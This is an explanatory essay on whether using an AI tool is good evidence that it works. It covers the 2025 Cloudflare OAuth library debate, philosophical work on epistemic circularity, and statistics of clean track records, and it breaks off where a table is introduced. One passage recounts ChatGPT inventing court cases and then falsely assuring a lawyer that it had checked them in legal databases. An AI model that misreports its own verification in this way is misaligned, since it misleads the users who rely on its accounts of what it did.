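# Is using an AI tool good evidence that it works? Personal experience, circular reasoning and systematic evaluation

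## What is the argument over experience with AI tools?

People who use AI tools at work often cite their own experience as a reason to trust them. For example, a programmer who has used a chatbot to write code for a year, and found that the code runs, might conclude that the tool is reliable, or at least worth paying for. The argument from use is this inference from "I use this tool and it works for me" to "this tool is reliable" or "this tool is worth using". Critics answer that the reasoning is circular, or that it is no better as evidence than a testimonial for a folk remedy. The dispute has been especially vocal in software development, where many people were early users of large language models (LLMs, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude) and many of them write blogs.

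People in this argument seldom define their terms. Reliability is the share of a tool's outputs, on a stated kind of task, that are correct or good enough. The kind of task matters because a model might nearly always format a date correctly but often misdiagnose a crash. Uplift is how much faster or better someone works with the tool than they would have without it. A fairly unreliable tool can still give uplift if its errors are easy to catch. If describing a job takes as long as doing it, even a reliable tool can give none. An anecdote is a report of one or a few cases that the teller chose after seeing how they ended. In a systematic evaluation, somebody fixes the tasks, the scoring and the comparison in advance. Benchmarks (standard sets of tasks with a marking scheme) and randomised trials (where chance decides who works with the tool and who works without it) are both systematic evaluations.

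### The exchange of mid-2025

Early in 2025 Kenton Varda, the lead engineer of Cloudflare's Workers platform, had Anthropic's model Claude write most of a library for OAuth, a standard that lets people authorize one online service to act for them on another. Such code decides who gets into an account, so mistakes in it are serious. Varda had thought of LLMs as "glorified Markov chain generators", programs that string words together by statistics without understanding any code. In the notes that Cloudflare (2025) published with the library, he recalled starting "on a lark" and expecting to laugh at terrible code. Instead, most of the code looked good to him, and when he told the model to fix the rest, it did. He insisted that security experts had checked every line against the published specifications.

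Varda is a better witness than most. He was hoping to confirm his scepticism, so wishful thinking about AI does not easily explain his report. He also estimated the time saved, writing in a comment that the programmer Simon Willison (2025) reposted that the library took him a few days and would have taken a few weeks by hand, "maybe months".

On 2 June 2025 Thomas Ptacek, a programmer at the hosting company Fly.io, published the essay *My AI Skeptic Friends Are All Nuts*. It drew 695 comments on the forum Hacker News in two hours, according to another post by Willison (2025), who quoted its main passages. Ptacek's best argument is that programmers have always been responsible for the code they merge into a product and have always had to read other people's code, so they can catch an LLM's mistakes in review as they would a colleague's. He also described an outage, in a passage that Ludicity's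 *Contra Ptacek's Terrible Article On AI* reproduces. He gave log files to OpenAI's GPT-4o, and within seconds it found corrupted storage records on a machine that his team had been complaining about for months.

Ptacek also cited a friend who felt he was "sipping rocket fuel" while colleagues without AI seemed to stand still, and who had "no reason to lie". This is much weaker evidence than the log files. Ludicity, a blogger who had found AI tools useful for some tedious problems, replied that an honest person can still be wrong, since "people have a spectacular capacity for self-delusion". In the same reply, Ludicity repeated an acquaintance's report of an agent (an LLM that carries out a task in many steps on its own) that spent five hours failing to repair some tests.

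Tim Bray, a veteran software developer who called himself a moderate on AI, based his argument from use on other programmers' experience. In *AI Angst* (2025), he wrote that talented programmers whose integrity he trusted kept telling him LLMs were helping them, and he reasoned that "the probability that they're all lying or being fooled seems very low." Their agreement is weaker evidence if they could all be wrong for the same reason.

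In *Trusting your own judgement on ‘AI’ is a huge risk*, Baldur Bjarnason argued that personal experience with an AI tool is not evidence that it works. Bjarnason, a web developer who has written a book on the risks of generative AI, used Varda's library as his example. He wrote that it was one person's experiment with no control, and that it had the same evidential value as a blog post by someone who took echinacea, got over a cold and attached their blood tests. "Self-experimentation is gossip, not evidence," he wrote. He also compared it to homeopathy. Someone hears about "water memory" from a friend, tries the remedy during their next cold, feels better and becomes less sceptical. But colds pass by themselves, so the recovery doesn't show whether the remedy worked. In Bjarnason's view, clever people are no less likely to be misled, because they are only better at convincing themselves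 that they were right.

Bjarnason conceded that programmers argue about JavaScript and TypeScript, two related programming languages, almost entirely on the basis of gossip, and he thought this mostly harmless because a wrong choice there kills nobody. But he wanted a technology that people are putting into everything at once to be treated like a new drug, with impartial studies before adoption. He thought Bray had the odds backwards and that the chance that the talented programmers were fooling themselves was "extraordinarily high". That claim did not meet his own standard of evidence, because he offered no measurement of how often programmers misjudge these tools, only a comparison with psychics and homeopaths.

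### Four claims under one sentence

"It works for me" can mean at least four things: that the tool can do some task, that it usually does the task correctly, that it makes the speaker faster, or that it will help the listener. In much of the argument, one side proves one of these claims while the other disputes a different one.

One good case that others can inspect is enough to show that a tool *can* do a task. Anyone can read the OAuth library, and its record of changes includes the prompts. The homeopathy comparison fails here because colds go away untreated, while a library exists only if someone or something writes it. In December 2023, in a passage quoted by Willison (2023), Danilo Campos argued that people who say AI is useless lose all credibility with everyone "whose lived experience of using the tools disproves the critique", and that they also damage other criticism of AI. His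 logic was right, because "useless" is a universal claim and a single honest success refutes it.

How to describe the task remains open. Glyph Lefkowitz, a programmer and self-described reluctant critic of LLMs who writes under his first name, went through the library's history. In *I Think I’m Done Thinking About genAI For Now*, he pointed out that the training data may well have included many OAuth programs in the same language, which would leave only a small adjustment for Cloudflare's platform. The library proves that Claude could write an OAuth library, but it is weaker evidence that Claude could write something new, and Glyph counted it as evidence that was not decisive. Models have improved a great deal since then, and the main question is no longer whether they can do difficult work.

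Reliability is harder to establish. On 1 May 2025, a month before the quarrel, Cloudflare disclosed a vulnerability in the library. OpenCVE's *CVE-2025-4143* (2025) rates it as medium, 6 out of 10. Before an OAuth server sends a user back to an application, it must check that the application registered the return address. The library made this check late in the process but omitted it at the earlier step, where it matters much more, so under some conditions an attacker could have impersonated a user. The library's author said that he had been well aware of the requirement and had thought about it a lot, but had forgotten to make sure that the check was in the code.

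One missing check doesn't establish an error rate, and human programmers make this mistake often enough that the standard warns against it. But the case is relevant to Varda's testimony because, by his account, experts had read every line, and a basic check was still missing. Their belief that the code was sound was sincere and well informed, but wrong on that point. Even a flawless library would have been only one output from a system that can answer the same request differently each time, which is what Bjarnason meant when he wondered whether Varda had just been lucky at roulette.

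The comparison with the untreated cold is fair for uplift, because nobody wrote the library by hand. Varda's "few weeks, maybe months" is an expert's guess at how long that would have taken. The time he did spend is also disputed. A Hacker News commenter, srhtftw, read the record of changes, found work running from 27 February to 20 March 2025, and concluded that Varda had done in one month what might have taken two. Varda answered that the same record showed about five days of heavy work, with minor changes scattered between his other duties. If five days is right, the gain would be threefold if writing by hand took three working weeks, and roughly eightfold if it took two months. The commenter's reading gives a twofold gain. All of these would be gains, but they would justify very different decisions about the tool, and examining the record more closely can't show which is right.

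Varda was careful about whether AI would help other people as it had helped him with the library. He called the library "a pretty ideal use case", with a well-known standard, a well-known platform and a clear specification. On the core of his own platform, which he knows intimately, AI had generally not seemed to save him much time, though colleagues who knew that code less well told him it helped them a lot. He found AI most useful for getting around in other people's code. Even one user's answer about whether this kind of tool helps therefore depends on the job and how well he already knows it, so a report that it worked for a Cloudflare engineer is much less useful without those details.

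Bjarnason listed four things that no one could learn from the project: whether Varda was really faster, whether adapting an existing library would have gone as well, whether the code was as good as another method would have produced, and whether he was lucky. All four concern reliability or uplift, rather than the claim that had shocked Varda, which was that Claude could write the library.

### The slot machine

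In *How To Argue With Me About AI, If You Must*, Glyph (2026) accepts that people get LLMs to do impressive things, but he thinks the tools probably lower productivity overall. He argues that individual successes don't rebut a claim about the average, just as a photograph of a jackpot doesn't rebut a warning that slot machine players lose money on average.

Suppose that each attempt with the tool takes *c* minutes of prompting and checking, and that an attempt succeeds with probability *p* and then saves *s* minutes of work. The average gain per attempt is *ps* − *c* minutes, which is positive only if *p* is greater than *c*/*s*. If an attempt takes ten minutes and a success saves an hour, the tool saves time on average when more than one attempt in six succeeds. A story about one impressive success shows that *p* is above zero and gives some idea of *s*, but it doesn't show whether *p* is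 a half or a twentieth. Errors that nobody notices until later would reduce the average gain.

As a rule about inference this is sound, and it is a good reason to discount many demonstrations, but it does not show that AI tools are a net loss. Casinos set their machines to keep a share of the stakes, so the gambler's average is known before anyone plays, whereas the average for an AI tool is still in dispute. Glyph bases his own estimate on studies he cites elsewhere and on his own bad experiences. In the earlier essay he called those experiences "barely even anecdata" and his analysis "hopelessly negatively biased". The comparison also has less force against a user who records every attempt, including failures, much as a gambler might keep an account book.

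Glyph's rule does not exclude that user. He chose not to call it "no anecdotes", because "data beyond anecdotes may be extremely expensive to produce" and he did not want to require a randomised trial before people could discuss their experience. He asks people who offer anecdotes to explain how they correct for the biases that LLM use tends to cause, and to measure what they can. This is much milder than "gossip, not evidence", and a working programmer could comply with it.

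### What "circular" can mean

Critics who call the argument from use circular make at least four different objections, and answering one usually doesn't answer the others.

Some users ask a chatbot whether its answer is right and count the "yes" as confirmation. In a Hacker News thread on Ptacek's essay, a commenter joked about having one agent write the code and a different agent review it, and another commenter added a third agent to review the reviewer. Such checks depend on the thing being tested, so whatever caused an error may also lead the tool to approve it. Philosophers call it bootstrapping when someone builds up a spotless record this way. Varda's argument does not have this fault, because people compared the code with specifications that Claude had no part in writing.

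Bjarnason's main complaint is that people's beliefs shape the experiences they then cite as support for those beliefs. Someone who expects a tool to save time remembers that it did. The observation itself is then unreliable, because the user might have reported the same benefit if there had been none. Varda began with the opposite expectation, so this doesn't explain his surprise at the code well, but belief could still have influenced his later guess about how many weeks he saved.

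It may also be that only satisfied people keep using the tools. Glyph had tried them "a little bit", nearly always with disastrous results, and felt no curiosity to go further. A survey of regular users would miss him. Even if every report in the survey were accurate, the overall picture would be misleading because disappointed people who stopped using the tools would be left out.

The last complaint is that enthusiasts disqualify non-users from judging. Ptacek opened by telling readers who had tried and failed to use LLMs six months earlier that they were not doing what serious users do. On Hacker News, a commenter who had spent $600 on Claude in a month told someone who had tried GitHub's Copilot and found it "kind of neat-o" that Copilot was "a bad yardstick". The problem is that this excludes unfavourable reports before anyone weighs them. Excluding them is sometimes right, because tools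 change and experience with an old one may be poor evidence about its successor. Ludicity acknowledged this but asked why the enthusiasts had sounded exactly the same six months before.

Critics have a similar rule for dismissing testimony. Bjarnason writes that people cannot trust their own judgement of chatbots at all, and Glyph worried that thoughtful acquaintances had begun to reason worse after months of heavy use. If using the tool disqualifies someone from judging it, no favourable report can count as evidence. Each side has found grounds for dismissing the other's testimony, and in June 2026 the engineer Charity Majors still saw "no natural feedback loop connecting enthusiasts with skeptics" (quoted in Willison, 2026).

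## When is it circular to trust a tool on its own record?

A good record is usually a sound reason to trust a source. If a forecaster was right about rain on 90 of the last 100 days, anyone who kept a weather diary can confirm it. Circularity becomes a problem when the only way to find out whether the source was right is to ask the source. Philosophers have worked on this problem since the 1980s, mostly using eyesight and fuel gauges as examples, and their answers help us tell when using a tool is good evidence that it works.

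### Alston's track-record argument

The philosopher William Alston (1986), in *Epistemic Circularity*, asked how anyone could show that sense perception is reliable. The simplest way is to collect a large sample of beliefs that people formed by looking and listening, and count how many were true. If 97% were, we could infer that perception is reliable. This is a track-record argument, and its form is ordinary. But somebody has to find out which of the beliefs were true, and that also takes perception. If a friend reports a goldfinch outside the kitchen window, the obvious way to check is to go and look. Using a camera doesn't avoid this, because someone must look at the photograph, and neither does using a machine that reads photographs, because someone must read its display.

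An argument is logically circular when its conclusion is also one of its premises, as in "the tool is reliable, therefore the tool is reliable". Alston pointed out that the track-record argument does not have this fault, since its premises are about goldfinches and trees. But someone who is repeatedly asked how they know there was a goldfinch will eventually appeal to the reliability of their eyes. The argument is therefore epistemically circular, which means that the person making it defends a source's reliability with premises they accept only because they already trust that source.

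Alston thought this less damaging than it looks. On many theories of knowledge, someone who sees a tree has good reason to believe it is there, unless there is reason to doubt it, without first proving that eyesight is reliable. If so, the premises of the track-record argument are justified and can support its conclusion. But the argument cannot convince someone who really doubts perception, because that person will doubt the premises too. Bondy argues instead, in *Epistemic Circularity and Transmission Failure*, that the premises of such an argument fail to pass their justification on to the conclusion.

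In 1993 Alston conceded that he was offering "a stone instead of bread" (quoted in the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *Epistemic Circularity*). A believer in crystal balls can equally claim that if the ball is reliable, its own record will show it. People who ask whether to trust a source want to tell good sources from bad ones, and a test that every source passes can't help them do that.

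### Roxanne's fuel gauge

In 2000 Jonathan Vogel made this kind of reasoning look much worse. His target was reliabilism, the theory that a belief is justified if it comes from a process that mostly produces true beliefs. In his example Roxanne drives a car whose fuel gauge is in fact accurate, but she has no evidence either way about its accuracy. In the version that Barnett (2013), in *What's the Matter with Epistemic Circularity?*, gives, she also can't see into the tank or remember whether she filled it. She reasons like this:

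1. On day one she sees that the gauge reads "full".
2. She concludes that the tank is full, because the gauge reads "full".
3. She puts these two beliefs together and concludes that the gauge was right on day one.
4. On day two the gauge reads a quarter, so she concludes that the tank is a quarter full and that the gauge was right again.
5. After ten days she has a record of ten correct readings and no errors, and she infers that the gauge is reliable.

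She has learned nothing about the gauge's accuracy, because she would have written down the same ten successes if the needle had pointed to a random level each morning. Yet every step seems acceptable under reliabilism, since her eyesight is good, the gauge is accurate, the deductions are valid, and inferring reliability from a long clean record is normally a good method.

Titelbaum's *Tell Me You Love Me* shows that a larger sample would not help. Suppose Roxanne knows in advance that the gauge is either always right or always wrong. Then one reading, treated in the same way, is enough to "prove" that it is always right.

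Stewart Cohen argued in 2002 that the problem affects every theory, not just reliabilism, on which a source can give people knowledge before they know it is reliable. Such theories reject the principle, quoted in full in Melchior's *Easy knowledge, closure failure or skepticism*, that a source can give someone knowledge only if that person knows the source is reliable. By this principle, Roxanne goes wrong at step 2, because she never knew that the tank was full. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that the principle does not require the knowledge of reliability to come first, so someone could claim to acquire both at once, each supporting the other. Ruling this out takes a stricter principle, that people must know a source is reliable before they learn anything from it.

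Even the stricter principle does not rule out one common mistake. Suppose a user has good outside evidence that a tool answers 90% of a certain kind of question correctly. She asks it fifty such questions, accepts every answer, counts fifty successes and decides that the tool is almost perfect. A tool that is right 90% of the time would get about five of the fifty wrong, and would have about a one in 200 chance of getting them all right. If someone had checked the answers and found all fifty correct, that would be strong evidence that 90% was too low. But nobody checked them, so she has no reason to change her 90% estimate.

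### What did Roxanne do wrong?

Nearly everyone agrees that Roxanne's method is bad, but there is much less agreement about why. Titelbaum's answer starts from the old idea, which he traces through Karl Popper back to Francis Bacon, that an investigation can support a claim only if it could also have undermined it. He calls an investigation that breaks this rule "no-lose". It has three conditions, which concern what the investigator knows before she begins and what she will have justification to believe at some specific later time:

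- At the start, she has no justification for believing the claim.
- At the start, she knows that she will not end up with justification for believing that the claim is false.
- At the start, she knows that if the claim is true, she will end up with justification for believing it.

Titelbaum illustrates this with a king of England who has heard from an unreliable source that Giacomo, a visiting jester, is a ladies' man. To settle the matter, the king orders Giacomo, on pain of death, to entertain the court with stories of his conquests, which must be true if he is a ladies' man and convincingly made up if he isn't. Every story Giacomo tells happens to be true. The king still has no better reason to believe the rumour than before, because he had arranged to hear such stories whether or not it was true. Roxanne is in the same position if she understands her own method, since she knows that she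 will record a match wherever the needle points.

Ordinary successful tests do not meet these conditions. As Titelbaum notes, someone who drills for oil above a real oilfield is bound to find some, but they don't know that beforehand, and a dry hole would have counted against them. Likewise, a user who sees a tool solve all twenty problems they gave it has not run a no-lose investigation, provided that they would have seen a failure. However, the definition covers only checks that are certain never to give an unfavorable result, and many self-checks sometimes give one. A chatbot that reviews its own essay, for example, may well find a mistake. It seems natural to extend Titelbaum's idea by degrees, so that a favorable result is weaker evidence when the check was less likely to expose an error.

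Jonathan Weisberg instead put the fault in Roxanne's last step, where she generalises. His No Feedback principle says, roughly, that beliefs inferred from a body of evidence cannot support a further conclusion more than the evidence does directly. Roxanne's evidence is ten positions of a needle. By themselves they don't make it more likely that the gauge is accurate, so the ten beliefs about the tank that she inferred from them can't either. The principle also rules out the reasoning of the user with fifty unchecked answers, which Cohen's does not. Briesen, in *Reliabilism, Bootstrapping, and Epistemic Circularity*, thinks it can form part of a defence of reliabilism. People can apply Roxanne's method to bad gauges as easily as to good ones, so the method often produces false conclusions, and a reliabilist can reject it as unreliable. Douven and Kelp, in *Proper bootstrapping*, think that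 Weisberg's ban is too sweeping and that milder restrictions would be enough. They have a point, since scientists often use a theory to interpret the measurements with which they test it, and those measurements can still contradict the theory.

Michael Bergmann holds that whether a circular argument is benign or malignant depends on whether the person using it has a reason for doubt. Someone who suspects that their colour vision is faulty has lost their grounds for every belief about colours, and can't recover them by reasoning from those same beliefs. Someone with no such suspicion, he thinks, may learn by circular reasoning that their colour vision is good. On this view, anybody who has heard that chatbots make things up has a reason for doubt that a chatbot's own assurances can't remove. But the view is too lenient as a general account. Roxanne's method is worthless even though she doesn't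 doubt her gauge and has simply never looked into whether it is reliable. Since she has no doubts, the encyclopedia uses her case to answer a similar view, which it attributes to Peter Markie and James Pryor, that the only fault of circular arguments is that they can't persuade doubters.

*Is Epistemic Circularity Bad?* defends a wider range of cases. The paper treats it as foolish to confirm a crystal ball by consulting the ball, and as dogmatic to believe a witness is reliable only because he says so. But when a witness gives rich testimony, a critical listener can use it to judge him. This is plausible because a long story can contradict itself or clash with what the listener already knows. A user who looks for contradictions in a chatbot's answer is giving it a test it could fail. Passing is only modest evidence, since a consistent invention would also pass.

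### Why a total ban would go too far

Refusing to trust any source until something else has shown it to be reliable leads to the problem of the criterion, which the ancient sceptics knew. To know that a source is reliable, people must know that some of its outputs are true. To know that, they must rely on either the same source or another one, which must also be shown to be reliable. People have a limited number of sources, so the chain of checks eventually returns to one they have already used.

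Perception seems to have this problem. Alston considered several indirect defences of it, for example that people who rely on their senses make successful predictions and that different observers generally agree. But people have to look to find out whether a prediction came true, and listen to find out whether others agree. He concluded that there is probably no non-circular defence, though he did not claim to have proved it, and he thought that memory and reasoning were in the same position. Melchior presents a trilemma in which people must accept knowledge as easy as Roxanne's, accept scepticism, or give up the principle that someone who knows one thing and knows that another follows from it also knows the other. Crispin Wright tried to avoid the problem by arguing that people may take the reliability of perception for granted without first having evidence for it, because otherwise no inquiry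 could begin.

Perception is what Alston called a basic source, meaning that any otherwise good argument for its reliability will use premises drawn from it. A defender of AI tools might ask why a chatbot should have to meet a standard that our own eyes can't. It should because an AI tool, like a fuel gauge, isn't a basic source. Roxanne could have put a dipstick in the tank, and people can run the code an AI tool writes, look up its references and measure the shelf that it said would fit. These checks depend on perception, memory and reasoning, which enthusiasts and critics both trust already. So the argument from use can avoid a circle that the defence of perception probably can't, as long as the user actually makes the checks.

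### Three ways to check an answer

Titelbaum complains that writers on Roxanne ask for "independent" checks but say very little about what makes a check independent. It seems that an independent check on a tool's outputs must be able to show that an output is wrong, and that its result must not depend on trusting the tool.

In 2023 a judge fined two lawyers $5,000 for citing "non-existent judicial opinions with fake quotes and citations" that ChatGPT had produced. The philosopher P.D. Magnus recounts in *On trusting chatbots* (2025) that one of the lawyers had asked ChatGPT whether the cases were real. It replied that it had double-checked and that they were in legal databases, but at that time it had no way to consult a database.

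Barnett has an example that fits this case better than Roxanne's. Raymond is visiting an island where knights answer every question correctly, knaves answer every question incorrectly and fools answer at random. He asks a stranger whether he is a knight, the stranger says yes, and Raymond believes him. A knight would say yes, but so would a knave, for whom the correct answer is no, and half the fools. If the three types are equally common, the answer raises the chance that the stranger is a knight only from 33% to 40%. In Barnett's view, asking a source about itself is not a special case, because Raymond should not have believed the stranger on any subject until he had some reason to think him reliable. The lawyer's question was a poor test for a similar reason, since a chatbot that has just invented a case may well also say that the case is real. Searching a legal database would have been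 an independent check, because an invented case would not have turned up.

Most users accept a chatbot's answer if it sounds right, rather than asking the chatbot to vouch for itself. This need not be circular, because a reader's own knowledge is an independent source. When Magnus asked ChatGPT about the James-Rudner-Douglas thesis, an idea in the philosophy of science, it told him that the name came from William James, Karl Popper and C. I. Lewis. A reader can tell from the name alone that this is wrong, because the answer leaves out Rudner and Douglas. But this check only catches answers that conflict with something the reader already knows. For other answers, the reader is judging by style. Style is some guide to what a human writer knows, because people who can write like physicists have usually learned some physics, but a language model can write like a physicist whether or not its physics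 is correct. It can produce other signs of quality just as easily. *Epistemic Alignment* (2025) cites a finding that users trust an answer more when it includes citations, even randomly generated ones.

If a wrong answer would have sounded as good as a right one, the user is in the king's position, listening to a performer ordered to be convincing either way. A user who counts every convincing answer as a success is building a record like Roxanne's.

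The check on a recent mathematical result was much stricter. On 24 November 2026 OpenAI released an AI-generated proof that the exponent of matrix multiplication is exactly 9/4. This means that multiplying two very large n-by-n tables of numbers takes about n^2.25 arithmetic operations, and no method can do it in substantially fewer. Many researchers had expected the exponent to be 2, so they could not accept the result just because it sounded right. Andreas Maier's *Matrix Multiplication Has an Exponent of 9/4, OpenAI Claims, and Not 2*, published that month, reports that the result comes with a formalisation in Lean. Lean is a program that checks proofs written in a formal language and accepts a proof only if every step follows from earlier ones by fixed rules, whoever or whatever wrote it. People still have to check that the formal statement expresses the theorem they care about, and they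 have to trust Lean's own code, but they do not have to trust the model that produced the proof.

When Lean accepts a proof, that shows the theorem is true but, like Glyph's photograph of a jackpot, it doesn't show how often the model succeeds. Estimating the model's success rate would require also counting the proofs that Lean rejected. But a mathematician who wants the theorem loses only time and money on the rejected attempts.

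An independent check can still be weak. The experts who compared Cloudflare's OAuth library with the published specifications did not rely on Claude's word, but they missed a flaw.

### Asking a second model

People often check one chatbot's answer by pasting it into another and asking whether it is correct. Suppose Roxanne fits a second fuel gauge. If it has its own float in the tank, agreement between the gauges is evidence that the reading is right, because separate faults would seldom produce the same wrong reading. If both gauges share one float, they will agree even when it is stuck. Two chatbots are somewhere between these cases, because different companies build them but train them on much of the same text.

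*LaunderBench* (2026), a test of how AI research agents keep track of where their information comes from, draws on older work in psychology and database research. Psychologists have argued that a widely shared belief carries extra weight only if people reached it independently, and database researchers have shown that a majority vote is not valid when some sources copy from others. Models can also share a weakness without copying a particular fact. *Trust, but Don't Verify* (2026) tested six models from four families, including Claude and GPT-5.4, on combining evidence from several sources. The models gave similar estimates whether the statistics in the sources were valid or fabricated, and they weighted possible and impossible confidence intervals equally. They were influenced by whether a source was written in the style of careful analysis. A user who asked one of these models to confirm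 another's summary might well get agreement and learn very little from it.

A second model's approval can be much weaker evidence if that model shares the first one's blind spots. Suppose that 10% of a tool's answers are wrong, and that a second model approves all the correct ones. If it also catches 80% of the wrong ones, about 2% of the approved answers are wrong. If it shares most of the first model's blind spots and catches only 20%, the figure is about 8%. The user can't tell these cases apart from the approval alone.

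But *Trust, but Don't Verify* also found that the models could detect fabricated statistics when they dealt with them in isolation. Asking a model whether a given confidence interval is possible, for example, may expose an error that the same model missed while writing a summary. Using a tool to check itself can therefore have some value. A user can measure how well such a check works by planting known errors and counting how many the model reports. This test is independent of the model's judgment because the user already knows which statements are false.

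### Magnus on chatbots as sources

Magnus asked whether people should ever believe what a chatbot tells them without confirming it elsewhere. He considered five methods that people use to assess other sources and found that all of them are less reliable for chatbots, at least to some degree. He thought that a chatbot could not be an authority, because it models discourse and has no concern for truth. A plausible style is little evidence that an answer is true, and checking whether the content is plausible only helps a reader reject absurd answers.

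Magnus's fourth method, which he calls calibration, is to test a source on the part of a subject one knows and then trust it on the rest. This is a respectable form of the argument from use, and it is not circular, because the user already knows the correct answers to the test questions. Magnus objects that a good record on those questions may not extend to new ones. When a human expert is right about everything the reader can check, it would be a coincidence if the expertise ended exactly where the reader's knowledge does. Magnus thought a chatbot's expertise could end anywhere. In 2023, ChatGPT explained the much-discussed argument from inductive risk quite well, but in the same session it gave terrible answers about the closely related James-Rudner-Douglas thesis, a label that appears in only a handful of papers.

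The remaining method is to consult several sources. Magnus thought that asking several chatbots is little better than asking one. If the user is also going to consult traditional sources, he asked, "why consult the chatbot at all?"

Checking an answer often takes much less work than finding one. Before November 2026 no traditional source contained the exponent of matrix multiplication, and running a program usually takes less time than writing one. *Epistemic Alignment* adds that few libraries or search engines can match language models in speed or in the range of questions they handle, so users have to weigh those advantages against reliability. The objection to calibration is a good reason not to carry a tool's record over from one subject to another, but it has less force against someone who uses the tool for the same kind of task every week. Magnus also doubted that a chatbot's reliability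 can sensibly be given as a percentage, because the figure would vary with the product, the version, the topic and the wording of the prompt. That is a reason to state the task and the version with any figure. He did not claim to have proved that chatbots are untrustworthy, and he allowed that other methods, or combinations of the five, may work better.

Some of Magnus's account is out of date. He submitted the paper in November 2023, and his thesis example came from ChatGPT 3.5. He argued that finding real quotations and citations takes ordinary database searches, which the chatbots he described did not run. Many current chatbots can search databases, open documents and run code, and LaunderBench exists because people now use them as research agents. Magnus also held that chatbots are the wrong kind of system for problems "about more than just words", which is hard to reconcile with an AI-generated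 proof that settles a famous question in computer science. His warning about style holds up better. The models in *Trust, but Don't Verify* were given sources, and a scholarly tone still misled them, much as it might mislead a human reader.

### Pritchard on reliability without trust

Duncan Pritchard (2026), in *Generative AI is untrustworthy*, concedes more than Magnus but reaches a harsher conclusion. He accepts that generative AI is very likely to give accurate results, but denies that it is a trustworthy source of information or that trusting it can lead to knowledge. Part of his case is that an informant deserves the kind of trust people place in each other only if they believe what they say, and he thinks a language model is no more capable of this than a thermometer.

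Pritchard also argues that people should not trust generative AI even in the way they trust a good thermometer, because its results are not safe. An outcome is safe, in his sense, if it could not easily have failed to happen. A parachute that opens 99% of the time but nearly jams on every jump is reliable but not safe, and nobody should trust it. Similarly, someone who concludes from the odds alone that their lottery ticket has lost is almost certainly right, but Pritchard denies that they know it, because they would have been wrong if a few balls had fallen differently. They can know it by reading the result in a respected newspaper, which takes care to print the correct numbers. He thinks believing a chatbot is more like reasoning from the odds. Chatbots are usually right, but their answers are produced without regard for truth, so any answer could easily have been false. As evidence, he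 cites the sources chatbots invent, and image systems that describe one picture correctly and fail completely on another that looks identical to people.

The parachute example is persuasive partly because a 1% chance of death is far too high, however narrowly the parachute fails or succeeds. When less is at stake, the frequency of errors may matter more than how close they are. Someone who needs meeting summaries could reasonably prefer a tool that is wrong once in a million, for no good reason, to a conscientious colleague who is wrong once in a hundred. Pritchard could answer that this person would still not *know* what happened in the meeting. But people who report that a tool works for them often mean that it gives good results, which it can do without giving them knowledge in his sense.

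"Generative AI" may also be too broad a category to judge. Briesen describes a similar difficulty for reliabilism. When Smith sees a maple tree through her office window, her method can be described as using good eyesight or as identifying a tree behind a solid obstruction. It seems reliable under the first description and hopeless under the second. Similarly, one exchange with a chatbot can be described as asking generative AI, asking a particular model for the capital of France, or asking a question that the model has answered correctly thousands of times. Generative AI in general might easily make an error, even if an error on that question is very unlikely.

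Chatbots usually withdraw a false claim as soon as a user points it out, which Pritchard takes as a sign of indifference to truth. The lawyer's ChatGPT instead stood by its fabrications when he asked about them. Indifference could explain both behaviors, and if so, users should not put much weight on a chatbot's retractions or reassurances.

Pritchard's conclusion is less severe than his title, because he allows that people can gain knowledge by using generative AI if they combine it with independent support, such as checking its answers for errors. His argument therefore applies to the lawyer who trusted ChatGPT without checking, but not to a programmer who tests the code. He doubts that AI agents will be more trustworthy, since they build on the same technology. But an agent can run the tests or search the database before it answers, so the tool itself can provide some of the independent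 support he asks for. When an agent reports that it found the cases in a database, the report may now be true, but it looks just like the false one that ChatGPT gave the lawyer in 2023. The user is still relying on the tool's own report until they open the court record.

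## What can a user learn from the results they see?

A user who opens the court record or runs the program has independently checked one answer. How much they can conclude from that check depends on the claim they want to support.

One checked result is enough to show that a tool can do a task, as with Cloudflare's OAuth library, or that it can fail. OpenAI described its published case studies of GPT-5 helping scientists as "curated illustrations" and "not a systematic sample". They can show that the model has contributed to research, but not how often a scientist who asks for help will get something useful, which takes many more cases to estimate.

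### How many successes are enough?

A user who gives a tool 30 tasks, checks every result properly and finds no failures still can't conclude that the tool hardly ever fails. A tool that fails on one task in ten would get through 30 tasks without a failure about 4% of the time (0.9^30 ≈ 0.042). The clean record therefore makes a failure rate of 10% doubtful, but it doesn't rule out a rate of 5%.

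There is a shortcut for this calculation. If a tool fails at rate *f*, the chance that it completes *n* independent tasks without failing is (1 − *f*)^*n*. Statisticians usually treat a failure rate as still possible if it would produce the clean record at least 5% of the time. The highest such rate is close to 3/*n*, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3 and the logarithm of 1 − *f* is close to −*f* when *f* is small. This is the rule of three. James Hanley and Abby Lippman-Hand explained it to doctors in 1983, in a paper with the apt title *If Nothing Goes Wrong, Is Everything All Right?*

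With 30 clean tasks the limit is about 10%, and with 300 it is about 1%. Someone who uses a chatbot several times a day could reach 300 tasks in a few months, so personal experience can in principle support a claim of high reliability. However, the tasks have to resemble the ones the user cares about and be separate tests. Thirty requests to reformat dates in the same spreadsheet are closer to one test than to thirty. The rule also assumes the user would have noticed any failure.

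### How strong is a clean record?

A likelihood ratio measures how far a record should change someone's mind, whereas the rule of three only gives a limit. The ratio is the probability of an observation if a claim is true, divided by its probability if the claim is false. After the observation, someone's odds for the claim should be their earlier odds multiplied by this ratio. A ratio of 1 leaves the odds unchanged.

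Suppose a user thinks a new tool is equally likely to be right 95% of the time or 80% of the time. One checked success has a likelihood ratio of 0.95/0.80, or about 1.2 in favour of the 95% rate, so it should hardly change their opinion. A checked failure has a ratio of 0.05/0.20, or 4 to 1 in favour of the 80% rate. It takes about eight checked successes to offset one checked failure.

But the evidence from repeated successes adds up. A 95% accurate tool gets 20 tasks in a row right about 36% of the time, and an 80% accurate tool does so about 1.2% of the time. The likelihood ratio is about 31, so a user who started with even odds between the two tools would be 97% confident of having the better one after 20 straight successes. If someone had checked 20 representative results this carefully, Bjarnason would be wrong to call their experience "gossip, not evidence".

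### Errors that nobody notices

Most users do not check this carefully, so they see only some of the tool's errors. Let *a* be the tool's accuracy, the share of its outputs that are correct, and let *d* be the user's detection rate, the share of its errors that the user notices. The share of wrong outputs is 1 − *a*, and the share of outputs that the user knows to be wrong is (1 − *a*)*d*. Everything else looks like a success. The apparent success rate is therefore

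1 − (1 − *a*)*d*.

If a tool is right 80% of the time and its user notices 30% of its errors, then 20 of every 100 outputs are wrong and the user notices 6 of them. To the user, the tool appears to succeed 94% of the time. They can report this figure honestly, with no wish to promote AI, even though 14 of the 94 apparent successes are errors.

The table compares a tool that is 95% accurate with one that is 80% accurate, at three detection rates. Its last three columns apply to a user who has done 20 tasks and noticed no error.

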